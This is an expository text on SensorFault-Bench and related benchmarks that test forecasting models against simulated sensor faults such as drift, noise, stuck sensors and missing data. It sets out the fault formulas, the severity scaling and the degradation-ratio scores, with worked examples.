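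Some public datasets include measurements that help identify faults. The Berkeley record, for example, includes each node's battery voltage, so a researcher can identify the period of failing power without relying only on strange temperatures. But voltage can't be used to detect a dirty probe or a wrong calibration. To measure how often those faults occur and how large they are, a plant would have to check its sensors against a reference at regular intervals and log the size of each error, the sensors affected and the likely start and end of the fault. It would also have to log the checks that found nothing wrong, because nobody can calculate a fault rate without them.

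## Building a fault scenario from a clean history

To measure what a fault does to a forecast, a tester needs two versions of the same input history, one with the fault and one without. A real fault supplies only the first, because nobody knows exactly what a healthy sensor would have recorded. Testers therefore start with an ordinary stretch of data, add a fault to the input history and keep the recorded future as the target. Let $X$ be the original history, $X'$ the corrupted one, $Y$ the target and $f$ the trained model. The effect of the fault on this forecast is

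$$\text{MSE}(f(X'),Y)-\text{MSE}(f(X),Y)$$

The model, the hours and the target are the same in both terms, so the difference must come from the added fault.

A history is "clean" if the tester has added no faults to it, but it may still contain faults of its own. In the Beijing record, forward fill has closed gaps of up to 24 hours, and some of the sensors may have drifted. The comparison is still fair because these defects are in both the clean and faulted versions, but it measures the effect of adding a new fault to existing ones. For example, freezing a channel that was already flat changes nothing.

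### From photographs to sensor records

The method became established in image recognition. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They applied each kind at five levels of severity and randomised the details where possible, so that each image got its own fog cloud. They wanted to measure average performance under common corruptions, unlike tests that search for the change most harmful to a particular model. They asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to show how a model copes with new ones. They supplied four extra types for other experiments.

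A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone adds snow to it, so its label remains correct. In forecasting, the target often comes from the same sensor as the history, so a real fault might have corrupted the later readings too. A test that keeps the recorded future as the target requires the model to predict the process despite the fault.

In *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings*, Benedick, Robert and Le Traon (2021) injected two artificial disturbances into sensor records to test classifiers. Dix, Manca and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers on simulated industrial data with gradually worsening quality problems. Dix and Manca later co-wrote SensorFault-Bench, the 2026 forecasting benchmark.

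Its immediate predecessor is *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025), which applied ten disturbances to six datasets. Most of them have a close counterpart in SensorFault-Bench:

| 2025 disturbance | Effect | 2026 counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Adds a constant offset | Drift |
| DyingSignal | Multiplies values by a factor below 1 | Attenuation |
| Noise | Adds random noise | Noise |
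| Outlier | Inserts one unusually high value | Spike |
| SlowerSampling, FasterSampling | Change the sampling rate for a while | TimeStretch, TimeCompress |
| FlatSensor | Holds a sensor constant for a while | StuckSensor |
| MissingData | Removes a segment | MissingData |
| WrongDiscreteValue | Puts a discrete sensor in an invalid state | None |
| OscillatingSensor | Switches a discrete sensor between two valid states | None |

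A discrete sensor reports one of a fixed set of states, such as "open" or "closed". SensorFault-Bench has no faults specific to such sensors.

The treatment of missing data changed most. In 2025, the model had to ignore the missing stretch and forecast from the most recent readings, which also changed the hours it had to predict. A difference in error could come from the gap or from the new target hours. SensorFault-Bench removes this ambiguity by filling the gap with the last reading and keeping the target hours fixed.

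### How severity sets the strength of a fault

Each scenario in SensorFault-Bench has one main parameter $\theta$, such as the size of an offset. The severity $s$, a number from 0 to 1, moves this parameter in a straight line from a harmless value to the strongest tested one:

$$\theta(s)=\theta_{\min}+s\,(\theta_{\max}-\theta_{\min})$$

In the Attenuation scenario, for example, $\theta$ is a factor that falls from 1 to 0.25 as severity increases. At severity 0.5, $\theta$ is $1+0.5\,(0.25-1)=0.625$, so the scenario multiplies the affected standardised readings by 0.625. The subscripts refer to the ends of the severity scale, so $\theta_{\min}$ can be larger than $\theta_{\max}$, as it is here.

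For each test history, the program draws a severity between 0 and 1 uniformly at random. It then draws which channels to corrupt and, if the fault lasts for only part of the history, where it begins. For noise, it also draws a random number for each affected reading. All these draws are independent of the data, so faults are equally likely on stormy and calm days.

Severity also determines how many channels the fault affects. MissingData affects all of them. In the other seven scenarios, if the dataset has $m$ continuous channels (those that are not discrete), the number affected at any severity above zero is

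$$k(s)=1+\big\lfloor s\,(\lceil 0.5\,m\rceil-1)\big\rfloor$$

The brackets $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ round down and $\lceil\ \rceil$ round up. Even the mildest fault therefore affects one channel, and the strongest affects half of them, rounded up. The rule gives these numbers for the four datasets:

| Dataset | Continuous channels | Affected at $s=0.25$ | At $s=0.5$ | At $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 11 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
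| Wind turbine | 65 | 9 | 17 | 33 |
| Transformer | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Traffic | 862 | 108 | 216 | 431 |

Beijing's twelfth channel, wind direction, is discrete, and only MissingData can alter it. Windmann and colleagues chose the limit of one half to keep these scenarios milder than a complete outage, and did not derive it from field data.

Because strength and spread increase together, the total corruption grows much faster than the severity. In the wind-turbine data, Drift adds 0.375 standardised units to 17 channels at severity 0.5 and 0.75 units to 33 channels at severity 1, so the sum of the squared changes is almost eight times as large. A higher error at severity 1 could come from either the larger offset or the additional channels, so Windmann and colleagues ran a separate check with a fixed share of channels.

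The random choice of channels matters most when the model forecasts a single series. In about 27% of histories, averaged over all severities, the channels chosen for corruption include the Beijing pollution series that the model must predict. The last-value forecaster uses no other channel, so about 73% of its forecasts are unchanged under Drift, Attenuation and Noise. The share is higher in the other four scenarios, which rarely alter the latest reading. A model that uses all 12 channels receives at least one corrupted series in every history.

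*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design for its benchmark, MuViS-C, which tests virtual sensors. These are models that use the readings of other sensors to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure. The benchmark corrupts one channel at a time and runs through every combination of ten faults, 20 severities and all channels. This shows which sensor a model depends on most, which random selection shows less directly. But it never tests several failures at once, and the number of combinations grows with the number of sensors, reaching 172,400 for the 862 traffic sensors.

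### The eight scenarios

In the table below, $x_i$ is the standardised reading in row $i$ of the 96-hour history. For faults that affect consecutive rows, $a$ is the first affected row and $j$ counts the affected rows from 1. The $z_i$ are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Scenario | Corrupted reading | Rows affected | $\theta$ at $s=0$ | $\theta$ at $s=0.5$ | $\theta$ at $s=1$ |
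|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | $x_i+\theta$ | All 96 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Attenuation | $\theta x_i$ | All 96 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Noise | $x_i+\theta z_i$ | All 96 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Spike | $x_i+\theta$ | One per channel | 0 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| TimeStretch | $x_{a-1+j/\theta}$ | 48 in a row | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| TimeCompress | $x_{a-1+j/\theta}$ | 48 in a row | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| StuckSensor | $x_{a-1}$ | $\lceil 95\,\theta\rceil$ in a row | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
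| MissingData | $x_{a-1}$ | $\lceil 95\,\theta\rceil$ in a row | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The value faults are Drift, Attenuation, Noise and Spike. One way to compare their strength is the mean squared change over an affected channel's history. For a history with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the strongest Drift and the strongest Attenuation both give $0.75^2\approx0.56$. The strongest Spike gives $7.5^2/96\approx0.59$, all of it from one reading. The strongest Noise gives 1.0, so by this measure it is nearly twice as strong as each of the others. How much each fault harms a forecast also depends on which readings the model uses. A spike has a 1 in 95 chance of hitting the latest reading, because the program places it at random in any row except the first.

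**The timing faults** are TimeStretch and TimeCompress. The formula often gives a time between two rows, so the program finds the reading by linear interpolation. With $\theta=5$, TimeStretch advances the channel by only a fifth of an hour per row. After 48 rows, the channel has covered 9.6 hours and is 38.4 hours behind. The next row returns to the correct time, which usually produces a sudden jump. With $\theta=0.1$, TimeCompress advances the channel by ten hours per row, and it soon reaches the end of the history. The channel then repeats the final reading until the window ends, so much of a strongly compressed segment is flat.

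Severity affects the step per row, $1/\theta$ hours, differently in the two warps. In TimeStretch the step falls from 1 to 0.2, with half of that fall reached by severity 0.17. In TimeCompress it rises from 1 to 10, but is still only 1.8 at severity 0.5. In both warps the misalignment grows from row to row, unlike a constant delay such as the heater record that arrived an hour late.

The availability faults are StuckSensor and MissingData. Both repeat the last reading before the fault, so the affected stretch is flat. StuckSensor freezes each selected channel at a separately chosen time, for up to 95 hours. MissingData creates one gap across all channels, for up to 48 hours. Windmann and colleagues set a shorter maximum for the gap because losing every channel removes more information per hour. They give the model no mask, so a forecaster that could use one gains nothing from that ability.

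The program chooses the fault's starting row at random from all rows that leave room for the whole fault, so most faults end before the forecast begins. MissingData reaches the latest reading in only about 1.4% of histories, averaged over all severities, and StuckSensor does so in about 5.4% of the channels it affects. The scenarios therefore mainly test whether a model can handle a flat stretch earlier in its history. A last-value forecaster's output is unchanged in almost all the MissingData tests, although in a real outage it would have to make many forecasts before the readings returned.

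### One short history at severity 0.5

Suppose the heated tank, whose temperature has a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, warms for five hours and then cools. The table shows its eight standardised readings under four scenarios. With such a short history, TimeStretch and StuckSensor each affect four rows. In this example, TimeStretch starts in row 3 and StuckSensor in row 4.

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
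|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Drift | −0.825 | −0.225 | 0.375 | 0.975 | 1.575 | 2.175 | 1.575 | 0.975 |
| Attenuation | −0.75 | −0.375 | 0.0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| TimeStretch | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| StuckSensor | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Drift makes every reading 1.5 °C too high. Attenuation moves every reading towards the tank's mean temperature, except row 3, which was already at the mean. TimeStretch slows the warming to a third of its true rate, so the readings miss the peak and then jump by 4 °C between rows 6 and 7.

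Faults of equal severity can change the history by different amounts. The mean squared change is 0.14 for Drift, 0.15 for Attenuation, 0.60 for TimeStretch and 0.81 for StuckSensor. TimeStretch and StuckSensor would change a flatter history less, whereas Drift adds the same amount regardless of how the tank's readings vary.

Suppose the next recorded value is 0.0 and we use the last-value forecaster. Its squared error is 0.36 with the clean history and 0.95 with Drift. TimeStretch and StuckSensor leave the error at 0.36 because they do not alter row 8. Attenuation reduces the error to 0.14 because the tank happened to be cooling towards its mean and the fault moved the forecast in the same direction. Since a fault can look helpful on a single history, a test has to average over many histories.

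### Where the limits come from

Windmann and colleagues based some of the limits loosely on published fault sizes. Balaban and colleagues collected gain factors as low as 0.3, and Attenuation goes slightly lower, to 0.25. The Noise limit of 1 lies between the two lower noise levels that Sharma and colleagues added to chlorophyll readings, 0.5 and 1.5 times the standard deviation. The limits on time warping are not estimates of real clock errors.

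The link to published values is weakest for Drift. Balaban and colleagues found biases of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value, but the benchmark's limit is 0.75 standard deviations. The same setting can therefore produce faults of very different sizes relative to the nominal value, depending on how much the channel varies. For a tank at 60 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the limit is 3 °C, or 5% of the nominal value. If a controller keeps the standard deviation at 0.5 °C, the limit is less than 0.4 °C, or about 0.6%, which is below the published range.

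Brandt and colleagues allow much larger changes in MuViS-C. Bias and noise both go up to 3 standardised units, following a common rule of thumb that readings more than three standard deviations from the mean are anomalous. A bias at severity 0.25 in MuViS-C is as large as Drift at severity 1 in SensorFault-Bench, so severities from the two benchmarks are not comparable. But MuViS-C corrupts only one channel, which partly offsets its larger limit.

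Anyone testing a particular plant can change the default limits, maximum share of channels and distribution of severities. An engineer whose logged thermometer readings never differ from the reference by more than 1 °C could set the Drift limit accordingly. The results would then describe that plant but would no longer be comparable with the published scores.

### Which faults qualified

Windmann and colleagues included a fault only if studies of sensor data, failure taxonomies or experts in the field had documented it. They also required evidence that the fault recurs in working systems, but not an estimate of how often. The fault had to be able to change the input history, but it did not have to make forecasting harder on every dataset.

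Other criteria concern whether a program can simulate the fault. The program must generate the fault from recorded data, control its severity with a single number and need little compute even at large scale. The test must not require access to the model's internals or a simulator of the plant. These conditions rule out attacks tailored to a model, feedback through a controller and faults that spread from one part of a plant to another. The benchmark also leaves out generic methods for creating varied or artificial data, because their suitability depends on the dataset and the task.

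SensorFault-Bench corrupts only the history and scores the forecast against the original record. Suppose the Beijing pollution sensor develops a bias and reads too high for months. A model that carried the bias into its forecast would match the sensor's future readings, but the benchmark would penalise it. This scoring suits a health warning, which depends on the actual pollution, but it doesn't measure how well the model would predict the faulty sensor's next readings.

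### Seven faults for training only

Adding faults to a model's training data can make it more robust. If the test used the same faults, a good score might only mean that the model had been trained on them. Windmann and colleagues therefore provide seven other fault families for training only. They adapted six from an earlier taxonomy of sensor failures and added PacketLoss.

| Training family | Effect on a channel | At severity 1 |
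|---|---|---|
| LinearDrift | Adds an offset that grows steadily | 1 unit at the end |
| NonlinearDrift | Adds an offset with a linear and a quadratic part | 0.5 units for each part |
| Scaling | Multiplies by a constant factor | Factor of 2 |
| TimeVaryingScaling | Multiplies by a steadily growing factor | Factor of 2 at the end |
| TrimmingConstant | Cuts off values beyond a bound | Bound of 1 unit |
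| TrimmingVarying | Shrinks the part of a value beyond a bound | Bound of 1 unit, damping of 0.6 |
| PacketLoss | Creates bursts of missing readings and forward-fills them | Start value of 0.25, continuation value of 0.9 |

The two sets share no scenarios, but some scenarios in one closely resemble scenarios in the other. A model trained on PacketLoss has already encountered flat stretches like those in MissingData and StuckSensor. Training on LinearDrift similarly prepares it for a constant offset. Scaling is less similar to Attenuation, because it enlarges the signal instead of shrinking it. The training set contains no added noise, isolated spikes or time warps, so an improvement on Noise would be stronger evidence than an improvement on MissingData that robustness carries over to unfamiliar faults.

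### Software for adding faults

Testers can corrupt their own data with existing software instead of writing the formulas themselves. The documentation page *Supported Fault Types & Mathematical Background* describes a tool with six faults: drift, offset, normally distributed noise, uniformly distributed noise, missing values and a stuck value. The tester specifies where the fault starts and stops, and the program keeps the original values for comparison. It marks missing readings but does not fill them, so the tester can try forward fill, interpolation or a mask.

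An offset equals a chosen rate times the mean of the signal during the fault, so the same rate gives the tank a larger temperature error in Fahrenheit than in Celsius, as with the published percentages. On standardised data the mean is often close to zero, so the offset almost disappears. The default drift also scales with the mean and is at most 0.01% of it per reading. For the tank in degrees Celsius, that is less than 0.6 °C over 96 hourly readings. A tester who accepted the default might conclude that a model withstands drift when the test contained hardly any.

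The default noise is instead scaled to the signal's standard deviation during the fault. This makes the setting independent of the signal's unit, but the noise is weak if the process is steady at the time. SensorFault-Bench uses the standard deviation of the training data, so its noise is equally strong in steady and variable periods.

### Same name, different fault

Anyone comparing results from these tools has to check the formulas, because the names do not always match:

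| Effect | SensorFault-Bench | MuViS-C | Fault-injection tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Drift | Bias | Offset |
| Steadily growing offset | LinearDrift (training only) | Linear drift | Drift |
| Constant factor | Attenuation; Scaling (training only) | Scaling | None |
| Reading fixed at one value | StuckSensor | Hard fault | Stuck value |

The usual engineering terms are closer to the second and third columns. *Sensing the Unknowns* (Attarha and Förster, 2024), a review of how researchers simulate faulty sensors, defines bias as a fixed offset and drift as an offset that increases linearly. Under these definitions, a model with a good Drift score in SensorFault-Bench has handled a constant bias. Gradual drift occurs only in the training set, so no score measures it.

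The stuck faults hold the signal at different values. StuckSensor freezes a channel at its last reading for a duration that depends on severity. MuViS-C fixes the whole history at a level that depends on severity, from close to the training mean up to three standard deviations above it. If the user doesn't specify a value, the fault-injection tool can use one 1% to 10% above or below the signal's mean during the fault.

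Attenuation is the easiest scenario to misread, because it looks like an ordinary gain error. It multiplies readings after standardisation, so it only shrinks the curve towards the training mean. An ordinary gain error multiplies the raw reading by a factor $g$, which also shifts the standardised curve by $(g-1)\mu/\sigma$. Suppose a sensor with a training mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5 loses 5% of its gain. With $g=0.95$, the shift is $-0.05\times100/5=-1$, so the whole history moves down by one standard deviation, which is more than the strongest Drift scenario adds. The Attenuation scenario with the same factor has a severity of only 0.07 and barely changes the history.

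In raw units, Attenuation corresponds to the reading

$$r_t=\theta x_t+(1-\theta)\mu$$

which combines a gain error with an offset that cancels it exactly at the training mean. A sensor that understates every swing around its usual level would behave like this, but one that reads 5% low throughout its range would not. The two faults are the same only when the training mean is zero. To simulate an ordinary gain error in any other channel, a tester has to multiply the raw readings first and then standardise them with the original training mean and standard deviation.

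## How a fault becomes forecast error, and how the loss is scored

The same corrupted history can ruin one model's forecast and leave another's almost unchanged, depending on how strongly each model relies on the altered readings. A linear forecaster makes this reliance visible. It multiplies each past reading by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

The last-value forecaster, for example, has a weight of 1 on the latest reading and 0 on all others.

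### What each fault does to a linear forecast

An offset $b$ on every reading shifts the forecast by $b\sum w_i$. A spike of height $h$ on reading $k$ shifts it by $h\,w_k$. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts it by a random amount with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2$.

If the forecast was already off by $e$ and the fault shifts it by $\delta$, the squared error becomes

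$$(e+\delta)^2=e^2+2e\delta+\delta^2$$

For noise, the middle term averages out over many forecasts. For offsets and spikes, it averages out if the clean forecasts are not too high or too low on average. When it does, the average error rises by the mean of $\delta^2$. The table gives this increase for four forecasters under the strongest Drift, Noise and Spike settings in SensorFault-Bench, with the spike applied to the latest reading.

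| Forecaster | Weights, latest reading first | Offset of 0.75 | Noise of 1 | Spike of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 56.3 |
| Average of four readings | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.56 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Continued trend | 2, −1 | 0.56 | 5.00 | 225 |
| Half the last value | ½ | 0.14 | 0.25 | 14.1 |

Averaging four readings does not reduce an offset, because all four are wrong by the same amount, but it cuts the effect of noise to a quarter. Continuing the latest trend amplifies noise, because a random error in the latest reading changes both the starting level and the slope of the forecast.

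A spike on the latest reading adds less error to the average than to the last-value forecaster, but a spike on any of three other readings can also add error to the average. If the spike is equally likely to hit any of 95 readings, the expected increase is $h^2\sum w_i^2/95$, or 0.59 for the last-value forecaster and 0.15 for the average. Randomly placed spikes and noise therefore favour the same forecasters.

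Averaging reduces the effect of noise but makes the forecast lag when the true value is changing. Suppose the true value rises by 0.2 units an hour. The last-value forecaster is 0.2 too low for the next hour, while the average, whose readings are 1.5 hours older on average, is 0.5 too low. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.25. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the expected squared errors to 0.29 and 0.31. The noise adds much less to the average's error, but the average is still slightly worse.

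For small faults, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear forecaster whose weights are the sensitivities of its output to each reading, but these sensitivities change with the input. A spike of 7.5 units is too large for this approximation. The forecast may barely change or change too much, and only running the test will show which.

The weights also explain why the placement of temporary faults matters. SensorFault-Bench places them at random, which estimates the average harm from a fault at an arbitrary time. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference model to choose where to place them. It hides one stretch of the history at a time from the model and measures how much the forecast changes. It scores each stretch on this change and on how near it is to sudden changes, peaks, troughs and strong fluctuations, then places the fault in one of the highest-scoring stretches.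 The resulting estimate is closer to the harm from a fault at a bad time.

### Clean error, fault-time error and the degradation ratio

Windmann and colleagues draw 10,000 test windows, each an input history with its target, from the last fifth of each dataset. A model's clean error, $\text{MSE}_c$, is its mean squared error over these windows without added faults. For each scenario $p$, the program then corrupts the same 10,000 histories, with a new random severity for each, and the mean squared error over them is the fault-time error $\text{MSE}_p$. The degradation ratio compares the two:

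$$D_p=\frac{\text{MSE}_p}{\text{MSE}_c}\qquad\qquad D_w=\max_p D_p$$

A ratio of 1 means the fault did not increase the error on average, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the error. The benchmark reports three numbers for each model: the clean error, the largest of the eight ratios ($D_w$), and the fault-time error in that worst scenario ($\text{MSE}_w$).

$D_w$ is the worst of eight averages over severity, so a single forecast at full severity can be far worse. Windmann and colleagues average over severity because two models may have the same error at severity 1 even though one started to fail at much milder faults.

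The benchmark uses the maximum loss across its eight scenarios so that good results in seven cannot offset a failure in the eighth. A mean would also weight the scenarios as if they were equally common, and the benchmark has no estimate of how common each one is. But the maximum depends on how strong the designers made each scenario, and the high limit for Noise makes it more likely than Drift to set the maximum.

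For any one model, the scenario with the highest ratio also has the highest fault-time error, because the clean error is the same in all eight scenarios. The worst scenario can differ between models, so comparing two models' values of $\text{MSE}_w$ may mean comparing one model's error under noise with the other's error with frozen sensors. An engineer worried about a particular fault should compare the models' errors in that scenario directly.

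### The 2025 score

In their 2025 benchmark, Windmann and colleagues turned the fraction upside down and calculated it separately for every window. For a disturbance $d$, the score is

$$R_d=\text{mean over windows and severities of }\frac{\text{clean error}+\varepsilon}{\text{disturbed error}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means little harm and a score near 0 means failure. The overall score is the product of the scores for all ten disturbances:

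$$R=\prod_d R_d$$

They chose a product because an average might dilute a complete failure in one disturbance, while the minimum would ignore moderate losses in the others. The product reflects both, but one large loss and many small ones can give the same result. Ten scores of 0.95 give $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$, and so do nine scores of 1 and one of 0.60. The product also depends on the number of disturbances. Eight scores of 0.95 would give 0.66, so adding disturbances makes the same model look less robust.

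Averaging the fractions matters even more. Suppose there are two windows, one from a calm day that is easy to predict and one from a stormy day that is hard to predict.

| | Calm day: clean → faulty | Stormy day: clean → faulty | Mean of clean-to-faulty ratios | Mean faulty error ÷ mean clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| Model B | 0.01 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.99 |

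The score in the fourth column (higher is better) and the score in the fifth (lower is better) rank the models in opposite orders. The 2025 method heavily penalizes the tenfold increase in error on the calm day, although the error is still small. The 2026 method adds up the errors first, so the stormy day dominates the score. If the harm from a bad forecast grows with its squared error, the 2026 method is the better measure.

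Averaging the ratios of clean to faulty error can also hide harm, because a fault sometimes improves a forecast by chance. In the heated tank's short history, Attenuation reduced the squared error from 0.36 to 0.14, a ratio of about 2.6. If the fault made the error five times as large in two other windows, their ratios would be 0.2 each, and the mean of the three would be about 1, the same as for a fault with no effect.

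Brandt and colleagues also divide error under faults by clean error, but they use the root mean squared error. Doubling that error quadruples the mean squared error, so their ratios are smaller than those in SensorFault-Bench for the same loss of accuracy. They combine ratios from several datasets with the geometric mean, which gives 2.4 for ratios of 1.2 and 4.8, while the ordinary mean gives 3. Inverting every ratio inverts the geometric mean, so the ranking of models does not depend on which error is the numerator.

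### The Beijing noise result by hand

The linear analysis is exact enough to predict a published result for the last-value forecaster. On the Beijing data, this model forecasts PM2.5, the concentration of fine particles, by repeating the latest reading for six hours, so noise on the other channels doesn't affect it. Noise of severity $s$ on the PM2.5 channel has a standard deviation of $s$ and adds $s^2$ to the expected error of all six hours.

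Eleven channels are eligible for noise, and the program corrupts $1+\lfloor5s\rfloor$ of them, so the chance that PM2.5 is among them is $(1+\lfloor5s\rfloor)/11$. Averaged over all severities, the added error is

$$\frac{1}{11}\int_0^1\big(1+\lfloor5s\rfloor\big)\,s^2\,ds=\frac{1.4}{11}\approx0.127$$

The model's clean error is 0.353, so its fault-time error should be 0.480. Windmann and colleagues report 0.477. With 10,000 windows, the random draws alone could easily cause a difference of 0.003. For the wind turbine, the last-value forecaster has a clean error of 0.389. The same calculation gives a fault-time error of 0.515, and the published value is 0.514.

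Most of the increase comes from the strongest faults:

| Severity | Noisy channels | Chance that PM2.5 is one of them | Share of the added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 9% | Under 1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 18% | 3% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 27% | 11% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 36% | 28% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 5 | 45% | 58% |

Every severity is equally likely, but the top fifth of the range contributes more than half of the added error because more severe faults are stronger and affect more channels. If the program always corrupted three channels, the average number here, the added error would be only 0.091.

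By the same calculation, Noise is this model's worst scenario because Drift and Spike add less on average. Drift's offset of $0.75s$ adds $0.75^2$ times as much as the noise, or 0.072. A spike of $7.5s$ adds $7.5^2$ times as much when it hits the latest reading, but that happens only once in 95 cases, so the average is 0.075.

### Why accurate models get worse ratios

The noise in this example adds 0.127 to the error, regardless of how accurate the clean forecasts are. The degradation ratio is 1 + (added error / clean error), so for the same added error, a model with a smaller clean error gets a higher ratio.

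This effect can be large. In the freeway traffic results, PatchTST and the seasonal naive forecaster both do worst in the MissingData scenario. PatchTST is a neural network that divides the history into short patches before processing it, and the seasonal naive forecaster repeats the latest day.

| Model | Clean error | Fault-time error | Increase | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.759 | 0.306 | 1.68 |
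| Seasonal naive | 1.270 | 1.537 | 0.267 | 1.21 |

PatchTST's error rises by only slightly more than the naive forecaster's, although the ratio makes PatchTST look far more fragile. If PatchTST's clean error were 1.270, the same increase would give a ratio of 1.24. Even with missing data, its error is 40% below the naive forecaster's error with intact sensors. Choosing the naive forecaster for its lower ratio would therefore give worse forecasts with or without missing data.

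The naive forecaster's clean error is also poor compared with that of a forecast that always predicts the training mean. In standardised units, this constant forecast has an error of about 1 if the test period resembles the training period. Its degradation ratio would be exactly 1 under every fault, because it doesn't use sensor readings as input.

When the clean error is very small, the ratio of faulty to clean error can become large. In a variant of the transformer test, Windmann and colleagues asked models to predict only the oil temperature, six hours ahead. Noise raised the naive forecaster's error from 0.021 to 0.160, a ratio of 7.5. Noise added a similar amount of error on the Beijing data (0.124, compared with 0.139 here), but the ratio there was 1.35.

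Image researchers faced the same problem. An early version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), divides a model's error on corrupted images by that of AlexNet, an older image classifier. A second score, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it compares how much the corruption increases each model's error. On this second score, ResNet, a newer and more accurate network, seemed less robust than AlexNet.

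When the seasonal naive forecaster replaces AlexNet as the reference, PatchTST's corruption error in the traffic example is $0.759/1.537\approx0.49$ and its relative corruption error is $0.306/0.267\approx1.15$. PatchTST makes about half the error of the naive forecaster during the fault, but the fault raises its error by about 15% more than it raises the naive forecaster's. Both values depend on the reference model. Windmann and colleagues found that dividing by a reference usually changed which scenario counted as a model's worst, because a scenario looks less severe when it also raises the reference model's error.

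Brandt and colleagues use a fixed standard that is easier to interpret, a forecast that always predicts the training mean. Their crossing severity is the lowest severity at which some fault on some channel makes a model no better than that forecast. At that point, the sensors have stopped being useful to the model. But the crossing severity depends on the worst combination of fault and channel, so one fragile channel can determine it.

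The fault-time error seems the better starting point for choosing a model to deploy, because the whole error affects the forecasts' users, not just the part caused by the fault. Windmann and colleagues also prioritize it when the size of the error matters. The ratio is more useful for checking whether a change to a model made it less sensitive to faults, since better clean forecasts alone could lower the fault-time error.

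### How stable the rankings are

The scores depend on several design choices. Windmann and colleagues changed these one at a time and compared the resulting rankings of seven models on each of the four datasets. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0.964 when they differ only by a swap of two neighbouring models. They also checked whether each model's worst scenario stayed in the same fault class (value, timing or availability).

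| Change | Lowest rank correlation for the degradation ratio | Worst scenario in the same class |
|---|---|---|
| New random windows and faults | 0.929 | At least 27 of 28 |
| More weight on mild faults | 0.929 | 26 of 28 |
| A quarter of channels at every severity | 0.964 | 28 of 28 |
| Half of channels at every severity | 0.857 | 28 of 28 |
| Negative Drift and Spike | 0.964 | 28 of 28 |

New random draws moved the ratios by 0.037 on average for Beijing and by about 0.01 or less for the other datasets. The largest change was 0.106, so a difference of a few hundredths between two models on the Beijing data means little. The exact worst scenario is also unreliable for Beijing, because it changed in at least one repeat for three of the seven models.

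Milder faults had a larger effect on the choice of model. Windmann and colleagues drew severities from a distribution with a mean of one third instead of one half. For the last-value forecaster on the Beijing data, the hand calculation then gives an added error of 0.053 and a fault-time error of 0.406, close to the published 0.408. The model with the lowest degradation ratio stayed the same on all four datasets, but the model with the lowest fault-time error changed on two. On the wind-turbine data, the new best model's error was only 0.001 lower. On the traffic data, PatchTST replaced ModernTCN, a convolutional network, with an error 0.042 lower. PatchTST has the lowest clean error there, and clean accuracy matters more when faults are mild. An engineer who expects mostly small faults would therefore choose a different traffic model from one who expects large ones.

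Fixing the share of affected channels changed the scores more than the rankings. By hand calculation, making a quarter of the Beijing channels noisy at every severity lowers the last-value forecaster's fault-time error by 0.036, while making half of them noisy raises it by 0.055. The average changes across all seven models were similar, at −0.034 and +0.048. The ranking by degradation ratio changed most on the traffic data with half of the channels affected, where five of the seven models also had a new worst scenario within the same class.

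Reversing the direction of Drift and Spike left every ranking by fault-time error unchanged. The linear analysis suggests a reason. An offset of $-b$ adds the same $b^2(\sum w_i)^2$ as an offset of $b$, and only the term $2e\delta$ changes sign. The check was also easy to pass, because Drift was the worst scenario for only three of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and Spike for none. For the other 25, the reversal could matter only if it made Drift or Spike worse than the scenario that was already worst.

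On three datasets, replacing the maximum over scenarios with the mean did not change which model had the lowest degradation ratio. On the traffic data, the model with the lowest ratio changed from DLinear, a linear model, to a GRU, a recurrent network.

None of these checks changed the strongest settings or the rules for placing faults within the history. For models that rely on the latest readings, placement is probably the more important omission, because few of the simulated gaps include those readings.

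Retraining a model can affect its degradation ratio more than any of the changes to the test. Windmann and colleagues repeated the training and selection of five models with three random seeds. On each dataset, the best model by clean error, by degradation ratio and by fault-time error did not change with the seed, and in 18 of 20 cases the ratio varied by at most 0.118. The largest exception was PatchTST on the Beijing data, which had ratios of 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 despite nearly equal clean errors of 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330.

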